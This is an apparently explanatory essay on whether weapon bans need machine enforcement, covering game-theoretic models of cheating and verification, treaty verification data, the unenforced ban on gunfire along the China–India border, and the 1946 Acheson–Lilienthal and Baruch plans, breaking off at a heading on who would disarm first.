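# Do weapon bans need machines to enforce them, and could advanced AI keep them stable?

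## Why banning weapons is hard without an enforcer

Arms control means limiting or banning weapons by agreement. States have made such agreements for about two centuries, and most have now joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, which governments usually class with nuclear arms as weapons of mass destruction. A ban depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping a rule, and on enforcement, which means stopping or punishing any violations found. Police and courts do this work inside a country, but no comparable body has authority over states.

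One proposal is to have machines enforce bans on powerful weapons. The argument is that a ban fails whenever a losing side can resort to a forbidden weapon before anyone stops it. It also holds that human inspectors and governments cannot watch closely enough or react fast enough to prevent this, but automated systems, perhaps including advanced AI, could. An enforcement system consists of the people, institutions and machines that together detect violations, judge them and act. Any such system has to settle who does each of these jobs and who controls those that act.

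### From fists to bombs

Two people with a quarrel might agree to fight only with their fists, since each would rather lose a fist fight than risk dying in a knife fight. But a knife would reverse the result for whoever starts to lose, and only a promise prevents them from drawing it. The stronger fighter can foresee this, which is a reason to bring a knife as a precaution. The weaker fighter suspects as much and brings one too, so both arrive armed even though both wanted a fist fight.

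Two people with knives could agree to leave their guns at home, and two armies could agree to use artillery but no nuclear bombs. In both cases, the side that is losing under the rule gains most by breaking it, and the stronger the forbidden weapon, the less chance the victim has to respond. The possible harm also grows with the weapon, from a wound by a hidden knife to the loss of a city to a hidden nuclear weapon. Still, some armed rivals keep such rules without an enforcer. Chinese and Indian troops, for example, have mostly kept to a ban on firing guns along their disputed border.

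In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) described a problem similar to the fist fight. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a third party such as "an effective sheriff", neither can count on the other to keep the peace. In many dealings, people keep their word because cheating would lose them future cooperation. Fearon pointed out that this does not help the gunslingers, however long they expect to go on meeting, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed and so unable to retaliate.

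Bringing a knife as a precaution is an example of the security dilemma. Each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe, so both arm even if neither wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with safety at home, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain, however, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its trade.

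The dilemma is worse when a trusting party has more to lose. Jervis observed that states have usually been much harder to kill than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, while one that a surprise attack could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Weapons of mass destruction make states more vulnerable, like the gunslingers. But they can also ease the dilemma, which Jervis thought was milder where two states deter each other because neither can protect itself. A complete ban would remove that mutual deterrence, so a state that hid a single weapon would face a rival with none.

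### Promises that nobody can rely on

The security dilemma often comes from not knowing what the other side wants. Fearon's gunslingers instead face a commitment problem. Neither can make a believable promise, because each could later gain by breaking it, and this would be true even if they could read each other's minds.

Fearon gave the problem a simple mathematical form. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. A wins a war with probability *p_f* if it strikes first and *p_s* if it strikes second, and war costs the two sides *c_A* and *c_B*. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least *p_f − c_A*. B will keep it only if A's share is no more than *p_s + c_B*. A peaceful division that enforces itself therefore exists only if

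*p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B*

Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war. If striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.55, any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. Then suppose a new weapon increases the advantage of surprise, so that A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.2 if it strikes second. Each side now needs at least 0.7 to refrain from attacking, which is more in total than there is to divide. Both would still be better off with a peaceful division than with war, but neither can be trusted to stick to it.

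Fearon thought that first-strike advantages have rarely caused war on their own, and that they more often shrink the room for agreement and so make other causes of war harder to manage. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that war was inevitable no matter what the diplomats agreed.

A further commitment problem is that a state about to become stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit that strength later, so a rival may prefer to attack now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the same mechanism explains preventive wars of this kind, pre-emptive attacks, and wars over assets that confer power, such as strategic territory. In each case, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power breaks the bargain. A secret weapons programme is an attempt to produce such a shift, so the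 speed of a violation matters as much as its size.

In a separate essay on arms control, Jervis concluded that, on this view of world politics, nobody can eliminate the possibility of war without creating a world government. Some writers have since suggested that an AI could act as the enforcer. A more modest approach leaves the parties without a ruler and tries to ensure that they expect to lose more than they gain by cheating.

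### When cheating does not pay

Let *G* be what a party gains if it cheats and nobody catches it in time, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *p* the chance of being caught in time. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

*p > G / (G + L)*

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, so inspectors who would catch one violation in five are good enough. If the penalty shrinks until *L* is 2, the threshold rises to 10/12, or about 0.83, and the same inspectors fall far short. Heavy penalties can make up for weak monitoring, and vice versa.

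The fist fight shows why a ban is fragile. *G* and *L* depend on a party's current situation, and both change when it is losing. For a government that is losing a war, a forbidden weapon might be worth 100 instead of 10. Even if *L* stays at 40, the threshold rises to 0.71. A government that expects to fall anyway may have much less than 40 left to lose, which would raise the threshold further.

*L* also depends on whether someone is willing to impose the penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, published a complaint that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because doing so would endanger the negotiating process. If that is right, real penalties are often closer to 2 than to 40. The U.S. Code also requires a pessimistic assumption about *p*. When the Secretary of State judges whether the United States could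 verify a proposed agreement, the Secretary must assume that the other side could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit.

False alarms, meaning reports of a violation where there was none, raise the threshold further. If an innocent party has a chance *f* of being punished by mistake, it has an expected loss of *fL* even when it complies, and the threshold becomes (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* at 10, *L* at 40 and *f* at 10%, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.28. A heavy penalty makes weak monitoring tolerable, but it also increases the harm from a mistaken punishment.

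Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out a fuller version for two states that deal with each other over many periods. A deal that relies on one side's own intelligence, without inspections, survives if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*[*W* − *V*]

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *δ* is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. *S* is the benefit of having the deal, which a state that cheats loses when it is caught or unveils the new weapon. On the right, *k* is the cost of trying to arm, and *W* − *V* is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that has been caught and punished. A weapon that is quick to build or decisive in use raises the right-hand side, so the deal requires closer monitoring.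 Coe and Vaynman noted that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side already expects a hundred.

The words "in time" in the definition of *p* hide a second condition. Somebody has to detect the violation, somebody has to decide what it is and what to do, and somebody has to do it, all before the weapon is ready. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to go from a decision to cheat to a usable weapon, so the condition is

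detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

Suppose, to use invented figures, that detecting a violation takes 30 days, deciding how to respond takes 45, and responding takes 30. The total of 105 days is too slow to stop a weapon that takes 90 days to build. Sensors that cut detection to one day would reduce the total to 76 days, which is fast enough. But they wouldn't help against a weapon that takes 30 days to build, because governments would still need 75 days to decide and respond.

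Coe and Vaynman proved that this condition is not always necessary. If monitoring is perfect and reveals no other secrets, two states can sustain a deal even if the response to cheating would be slow and ineffective. The watching side would see a violation at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of an arms race. A fast response is therefore essential for stopping a weapon, but less important for making an agreement worth signing. This offers little reassurance if one use of the weapon would be a catastrophe, or if a party has scrapped its own arms to join.

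A ban is also harder to maintain when more groups can break it. Suppose 1,000 independent groups can each make a forbidden weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of committing a violation that nobody stops. The chance of a year without any such violation is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore 63% in a year, and over 99% in five years. To bring the yearly risk down to 5%, each group's chance would have to fall about twentyfold, to 0.005%. Real groups are not independent, since they may share suppliers or copy one another, so the exact figures mean little. But a failure rate that is tolerable with two governments becomes intolerable when many groups can make the weapon. Some small groups are also indifferent to punishment. With *L* near zero, the threshold for *p* approaches 1, and only physically preventing the violation will work.

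### Inspection that reveals too much

States that want an agreement rarely allow enough inspection to make *p* high enough. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also show it how to attack the other. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If the trade-off is mild, some level of inspection satisfies both sides, but if it is severe, any inspection that would reassure the inspecting side is too dangerous for the side being inspected, and they reach no agreement.

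Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the war followed in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspection and the war would not have happened. That assumes Washington would have accepted a clean report, which is harder to establish than Iraq's reasons for obstructing inspectors.

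Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. A battleship took years to build, in a yard that spies and journalists could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were dual use, meaning they had both peaceful and military uses, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have told the difference, and Britain would not admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Newer technology has not removed the difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so states trying to restrict the military side risk giving up civilian uses they value.

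Better inspection methods can reduce the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. American negotiators later devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without exposing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. This would in principle remove the trade-off, but each side would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that the adversary had not infiltrated it, and the same would apply to a machine in that role.

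### How states have checked one another so far

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026, written with James McKeon) distinguishes monitoring civilian nuclear activity from verifying arms control between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian activity inside a state to detect in good time whether anyone is diverting nuclear material that could go into weapons. In arms control verification, rivals agree on a protocol for deciding whether each is keeping to limits on its arsenal or to a ban on tests, using checks that can range from resident inspectors to sensors on another continent. Civilian monitoring can rely on accounting records and routine access to declared sites, but arms control verification directly involves military secrets, so the trade-off between transparency and security tends to be sharper.

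The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, covers arms control agreements since 1817 and shows how much arms control practice has varied. Several teams of researchers and students analysed it in a two-day sprint in April 2026. Two of the teams attribute the same 99 verification mechanisms to different numbers of treaties, 31 and 33, but the broad patterns are large enough that a discrepancy of this kind doesn't change them.

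*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements provide for no oversight. Oversight in the rest ranges from consultation to states' reports on themselves to independent verification. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

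*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification provisions. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover, and provisions on national technical means (a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors).

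| Agreement | Subject | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Long-range nuclear arms | Two | 58.7 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear arms | Two | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | Two | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | Several | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights | Many | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Many | 18.8 |
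| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | Many | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction on the sea floor | Many | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but danger explains the ranking poorly. The treaty banning biological weapons, which could kill on a vast scale, ranks near the bottom. The team attributes such outliers to the politics of the negotiations. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to insist on strict checks, but larger groups of states lacked that balance. The scores measure a treaty's text, so a high score doesn't prove that the checks worked.

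Who inspects also depends largely on the number of parties. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report that the two sides inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties. In treaties with more members, states inspect one another in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects them in 26%, and an existing outside body does so in 21%. International bodies run only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but they run 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges, in which one party accuses another.

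### Three premises about people

The case for machines rests on three separate claims, that people are too few to watch, too slow to respond and too partial to be trusted. Each claim supports a different role for machines. A shortage of watchers is a reason to install sensors and software that sifts their data. Slowness can be a reason to let software decide or act, which gives it much more power. Partiality is a reason to let it judge. Someone could consistently accept machine monitoring without letting software decide, act or judge.

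Staffing figures give some support to the claim that inspectors are scarce. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that about 100 inspectors enforce the chemical weapons ban, and that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. International inspectorates already compensate with equipment, using remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The claim would fail for any weapon that a small staff can reliably track, as naval attachés once tracked battleships. It would also fail if the real shortage were of access rather than inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors to blanket Iraq would have cost little compared with the war. Inspections lacked Saddam's consent, which cameras would also have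 required.

Whether people are too slow to enforce a ban depends on the weapon. They are fast enough wherever they can comfortably detect a violation, decide what to do and respond within the breakout time. Delay is also not a reason to use machines if it comes from governments that already know about a violation and hesitate to act. Better data would not help, and letting machines decide instead carries its own risk. Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe the American missile that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count. A Military Times investigation found that the likely cause was stale data, processed by an AI-driven targeting system, that still marked the school as a military compound. The people in the chain had little time to notice. An enforcement system built for speed would be exposed to the same kind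 of error.

There is evidence that human enforcement is partial. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, and they propose automatic triggers that would not depend on anyone's willingness to accuse. The evidence of partiality would be weaker if human inspectorates regularly produced findings that the accused state's own allies accepted. Partiality would also fail as an argument for machines if automated systems turned out to be biased toward whoever builds them, supplies their data or can switch them off. Even with an automatic trigger, governments must still decide what follows, and Panda judges that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, with technology a lesser limit. An Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysis of the treaty data places the difficulty within countries,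 in whether anyone there is willing to give something up to keep an agreement going.

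## The ban on firing guns along the China–India border

India and China, which both have nuclear weapons, have never agreed on where their border runs. Their troops face each other across the Line of Actual Control, which runs through the Himalayas and roughly separates the ground each army holds. Since 1996 the two governments have forbidden their troops to fire guns near it. No outside body enforces this ban, yet soldiers have fought there with fists, stones and clubs while carrying guns they did not use. The border is therefore the nearest real example of rivals who agree to fight only with their fists.

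### The agreements of 1993 and 1996

The Stimson Center's copy of the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace along the Line of Actual Control* (1993) gives the earlier terms. Under Article 1, neither side may "use or threaten to use force against the other by any means", and anyone who crosses the line must pull back when the other side warns them. The two governments also promised to keep troops near the line to a minimum compatible with friendly relations, give notice of larger exercises, and deal with problems through meetings between border personnel. Article 7 leaves verification for later, committing them only to agree on what checks they need, and no inspectorate has followed.

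In 1996 India and China added a more specific rule. The Indian news site Firstpost quotes Article 6, under which neither side may "open fire", use hazardous chemicals, set off blasts, or hunt with guns or explosives within two kilometres of the line. Because the rule covers hunting, a soldier who hears a shot near the line doesn't have to wonder whether it came from a hunter.

Each army answers only to its own government. Soldiers at the border watch for violations, and each government judges for itself whether the other has broken the ban. If it decides the other has, it can respond only with its own diplomats, trade policy and troops.

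### The fight in the Galwan Valley

Chadha (2024), in *Negotiating the India-China Standoff*, pieced together the 2020 border crisis from both governments' statements and interviews with Indian officials. In April, China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet towards the border in eastern Ladakh, and India sent forces too. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed on steps to separate their troops. But on the night of 15 June, soldiers from the two sides fought in the Galwan Valley, in the first deadly clash on the border since 1975.

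In the 2020 clash, the two sides fought with fists, stones and bamboo poles studded with nails, according to KTVZ's *4 Chinese soldiers died in bloody India border clash last year* (2021). The Quint, an Indian news site, cited reports that the Chinese troops also had iron rods and batons wrapped in barbed wire. Liu, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that neither side used firearms or explosives, and that India had 20 dead and 76 injured.

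The Indian soldiers were carrying guns. According to Rediff's *Border troops always carry arms, clarifies Jaishankar* (2020), the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi had asked why the men had gone "unarmed to martyrdom". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that they had carried arms, as all troops on border duty do, but that by long-standing practice they did not use firearms in face-offs. Jaishankar had a political reason to deny sending soldiers out defenceless. But the Chinese government had good reason to publicise any Indian gunfire, and it reported none. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 19, 2020*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the spokesperson blamed India for the whole affair but described only "fierce physical conflicts".

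The governments disagree about almost everything else that happened that night. India says Chinese troops tried to put up structures just across the line and turned violent when Indian troops stopped them. China says Indian troops crossed the line and attacked Chinese officers and soldiers who had come to negotiate. Zhao insisted in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2020* that the line in this sector was "clear". India called its own position on the valley "historically clear", but the two governments put the line in different places.

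The number of deaths is also unsettled. China gave no figure for eight months, then named four dead soldiers in February 2021. CCAS's *CHINA-INDIA*, a commentary from an Indian research centre, pointed out that China had listed the men it was honouring without giving a total, and that Indian Army and American sources put the Chinese dead at around 45. Police in Nanjing detained Qiu Ziming, a blogger who had argued that more than four must have died.

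On the official figures, India lost five men for every Chinese soldier killed. Its troops kept to the rule even though they were losing and had guns within reach, the situation in which the argument about fists and bombs predicts a violation. If the estimate of 45 Chinese deaths is right, China lost more men than India, and nobody has reported that its troops fired either.

### Warning shots and the years since

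Soon after the clash, India changed its rules on using weapons along the line. The Indian press reported that commanders on the spot could now allow gunfire in extraordinary circumstances. Talks then stalled, and on 2 August the senior commanders met for nearly eleven hours without agreeing on anything. At the end of that month, India launched Operation Snow Leopard. Its troops took up positions overlooking a Chinese garrison near the lake Pangong Tso and put tanks on two passes that had held none before.

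Indian media reported that Indian troops fired warning shots during this operation on 30 August. The first gunfire in 45 years that both governments acknowledged took place on 7 September. Each government blamed the other, and neither reported casualties. Three days later the two foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed, in the first joint statement of the crisis, to abide by all existing border agreements.

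The armies went back to fighting without guns. In December 2022 soldiers fought with nail-studded clubs at Yangtse, in the eastern sector of the border, and dozens were injured. On 21 October 2024 the governments agreed on patrolling at Depsang and Demchok, the last two places in Ladakh where they had not pulled their troops apart. Jaishankar announced that December that this disengagement was complete. Chadha notes that more than 100,000 troops were still deployed there.

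In 2026 the tension moved to Arunachal Pradesh, an eastern Indian state that China claims. AsiaOne's *India says border peace critical to ties with China* (2026) relays an Indian report that patrols came face to face near the village of Taksing in late July, 2.5 kilometres inside Indian-controlled territory. The Chinese patrol withdrew, but Chinese troops returned in early August and pitched tents. An Indian defence spokesperson called such reports unsubstantiated, and China described the border as "generally stable".

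But in October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, Shatrujeet Singh Kapoor, confirmed that a face-off was going on at several places in Arunachal Pradesh. Mithun MK (2026), in *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal*, reports that the force plans to train all of its roughly 95,000 personnel for combat like that at Galwan by the end of 2027. In IANS's *Army veteran questions context of ITBP chief's remarks on 'border clashes'* (2026), the retired general Sanjay Kulkarni denied that there had been any confrontation and attributed the matter to differing perceptions of where each side may patrol.

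The most senior commanders in the eastern sector met for the first time in September 2026. Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026) reported another round in November. An Indian spokesperson quoted in IANS's *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently* (2026) said such meetings were meant to keep the peace and prevent escalation. None of these reports mentions gunfire.

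### Why the soldiers did not shoot

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how rivals might keep to limits that nobody enforces. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate first. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning choices each person makes because they expect the other to make them too. He argued that limits in war often work the same way. Enemies who cannot bargain over details can still settle on a limit that stands out, such as a river or no poison gas at all. A rule allowing a little gas would leave them guessing how much, where and when.

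The border agreements are an unusually good test of this idea because the same two armies accepted both vague rules and a sharp one, and the vague rules failed. India complained in September 2020 that China had massed troops in breach of the 1993 and 1996 agreements, but "a minimum level" of forces has no obvious number. Both sides also promised to respect the line, yet according to Kulkarni's interview with IANS, India considers it nearly 3,488 kilometres long and China 2,000. Even the promise not to use force failed at Galwan, but the ban on opening fire held that night. Both sides can tell whether a gun has been fired without agreeing on where the line runs.

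The shots of September 2020 fit this explanation less well. Both governments knew that somebody had fired, but even with a clear rule they could not agree on who had broken it. Schelling also thought that crossing an obvious limit is dangerous because there may be no obvious place to stop afterwards, but the armies did stop. They may have fallen back on another clear distinction, between firing into the air and firing at people, or something other than the clarity of the rule may have restrained them.

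New weapons could also make the rule less clear. Kapoor's force has set up drone platoons in every border battalion. A drone that shoots at soldiers plainly breaks the ban on opening fire, but it is harder to say whether a drone that rams them also breaks it.

Fear of a larger war is a reason to want a limit. A soldier who fires might win a scuffle over a patrol route, but the other side can fire back and call on its army. In the earlier terms for the decision to cheat, the gain *G* is small and the possible loss *L* is enormous. Consistent with this, the two governments' foreign ministers spoke within two days of the Galwan clash and agreed not to escalate.

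But fear alone cannot explain the ban. India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, and their troops have fired guns and artillery at each other across a disputed line in Kashmir for decades. Fear also did not stop India from sending tanks onto the passes in August 2020. Most likely, the danger of war made both armies want a limit, and the ban on firing gave them one that each could expect the other to recognise.

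Repeated contact probably helped too, though the evidence for it is weaker. The two armies expect to keep meeting and, unlike Fearon's gunslingers, an army that loses a patrol can still retaliate. India has tried to discourage trouble by insisting that wider relations depend on peace at the border, while China has asked India to keep the dispute in "an appropriate position". The economic penalty for trouble looks modest. According to Jairam Ramesh, an Indian opposition politician, India's trade deficit with China reached a record $112 billion in 2025–26, so Indian buyers were still purchasing Chinese goods on a large scale.

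A meeting between commanders did not prevent the fight at Galwan nine days later. The firing ban did not depend on meetings either, at least between senior commanders. It had held for years in Ladakh before the top commanders there first met in June 2020, and in the east, where their counterparts did not meet until 2026. Chadha counts 21 rounds of senior commanders' talks by late 2024, and credits Operation Snow Leopard, an Indian show of force, with making China more willing to negotiate. The interviews behind that judgement were all with Indian officials, so it may overstate the operation's effect.

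Any restraint that governments want depends on the soldiers holding the guns. The fight at Galwan severely tested this, because it killed an Indian colonel, Santosh Babu, and a Chinese battalion commander, Chen Hongjun. Their men fought at night, at close quarters, and still did not shoot. This suggests that habit and standing orders restrained them more than any instructions given during the fight.

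If orders alone had prevented shooting, there should have been more of it after India loosened them. Shots were fired within three months, but tensions had also risen, and it is unclear which army fired on 7 September. At Yangtse two years later, soldiers again fought with clubs. This kind of discipline also hurts a government politically. Many voters would share the view behind Gandhi's question in 2020, that a government should not let its soldiers die with their guns unused.

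### Why a hidden weapon is a harder case

The ban on firing guns along the border is a clear counterexample to the claim that every ban on a stronger weapon needs machines to enforce it. People alone enforced this one, and it mostly held even though they were as partial as proponents of machine enforcement assume, with each government blaming the other for every incident.

However, the rule is easier to keep than a ban on weapons of mass destruction, because it prohibits firing guns but lets both armies have them. Soldiers who break it gain a few seconds of surprise against opponents who can shoot back. A state that had scrapped its weapons of mass destruction could not respond in kind if another state cheated.

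Violations of the firing ban are also easy to detect, because the soldiers it protects are close enough to hear a gunshot. By contrast, a government can break a ban on biological weapons in a closed laboratory, with equipment that also makes vaccines, and its rivals may learn nothing until the weapon is ready. To find out sooner, they would need some way to see inside the laboratory.

The number of parties also matters. Each side has tens of thousands of soldiers, but they belong to only two armies, each with commanders who can order their troops to hold fire and a government that has to deal with the consequences if they shoot. A small group making a weapon in secret may have no rival it expects to meet again and no territory to lose.

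In 2020, India and China were fighting over a few valleys and patrol routes, and neither government was close to defeat. They had fought a full war over this border in 1962, with rifles and artillery. Neither has faced a loss on that scale since 1996, so it is unknown whether the ban would survive one.

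## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In 1946 the United States proposed to ban atomic weapons everywhere and to create an international body that would own the world's uranium and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. This was the first serious plan to enforce a worldwide ban on a weapon of mass destruction. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would control the international body or who would disarm first.

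In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control them. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The committee relied on five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Another was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The other three were business executives. Their report, published in March 1946, is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

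### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that inspection would not work if governments kept their own nuclear industries and merely promised not to make bombs. Most of the steps toward nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with material it was allowed to make.

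That would take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant of one type. Inspectors would have to check individuals as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Able people would not want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, which the consultants called an "immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and could not search for a factory based on a principle they had never heard of.

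The consultants worried most that as long as governments competed for uranium and nuclear plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start a secret programme. This was the security dilemma again. Better staff would not have solved it, and a large force of foreign inspectors questioning a country's citizens could make it worse.

### An authority that would own the mines

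The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run some power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive meant to make it useless for bombs. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible, so this part of the plan was less safe than its designers believed.

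The monopoly would have made violations much easier to recognise, because any mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to find out where the ore was going. The ban on gunfire along the China–India border also makes violations easier to recognise. Uranium suited this approach because no one could make a bomb without it, and rich deposits occurred in relatively few places. The consultants thought that a country might hide one site of a secret programme but not the whole chain from mine to bomb.

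The Authority would have been much weaker against a government that openly sent troops to seize an international plant on its own territory. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, others could seize those on theirs.

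*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes an example from the drafting of the report. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize its factory. The ruler still needs about a year to make a bomb. In that time the other members go to war with conventional weapons, and the factory is their first target. Detection takes almost no time because the staff know at once that they have been expelled, so governments can spend nearly all of the breakout time deciding and responding.

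But spreading the plants would have shortened the breakout time. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American delegate Bernard Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but 12 months with a seized plant, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The plan therefore gave up some breakout time in exchange for a clearer warning.

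The consultants left the question of who would control the Authority mostly to later negotiation. They suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. They also did not propose any punishments. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told them that punishment was a matter for the Security Council.

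### Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority but reduced its role in mining, and he added penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The offences he listed included possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property and wilfully interfering with its work.

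Under the United Nations Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China can each veto enforcement action by the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic violations. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. A violator that can block its own punishment has little to lose, so *L*, in the earlier description of the decision to cheat, is small even if inspectors are certain to catch it. Removing the veto was meant to make *L* large. But the Council had no army of its own, so the penalty still depended on whether governments were willing to fight.

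Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed Baruch's sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal granted that the original plan was only a warning device, but he and the others argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch's proposal also reversed American policy. Wu recounts that during the drafting of the UN Charter, the United States had supported the veto because it would not let others order American forces into action without its consent.

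Some American critics thought the veto Baruch was fighting over hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe also consider the veto strategically irrelevant. This is convincing as a matter of military power, since a Soviet veto in New York could not have stopped American bombers. But the voting rule would have determined who could declare a violation and call for war in the name of the United Nations.

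The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. If the veto had been removed, they could have authorised force against the Soviet Union, while Moscow had little chance of winning a majority against Washington. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American". The Soviet Union also argued that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter, according to a contemporary report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* (1946).

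### Who would disarm first

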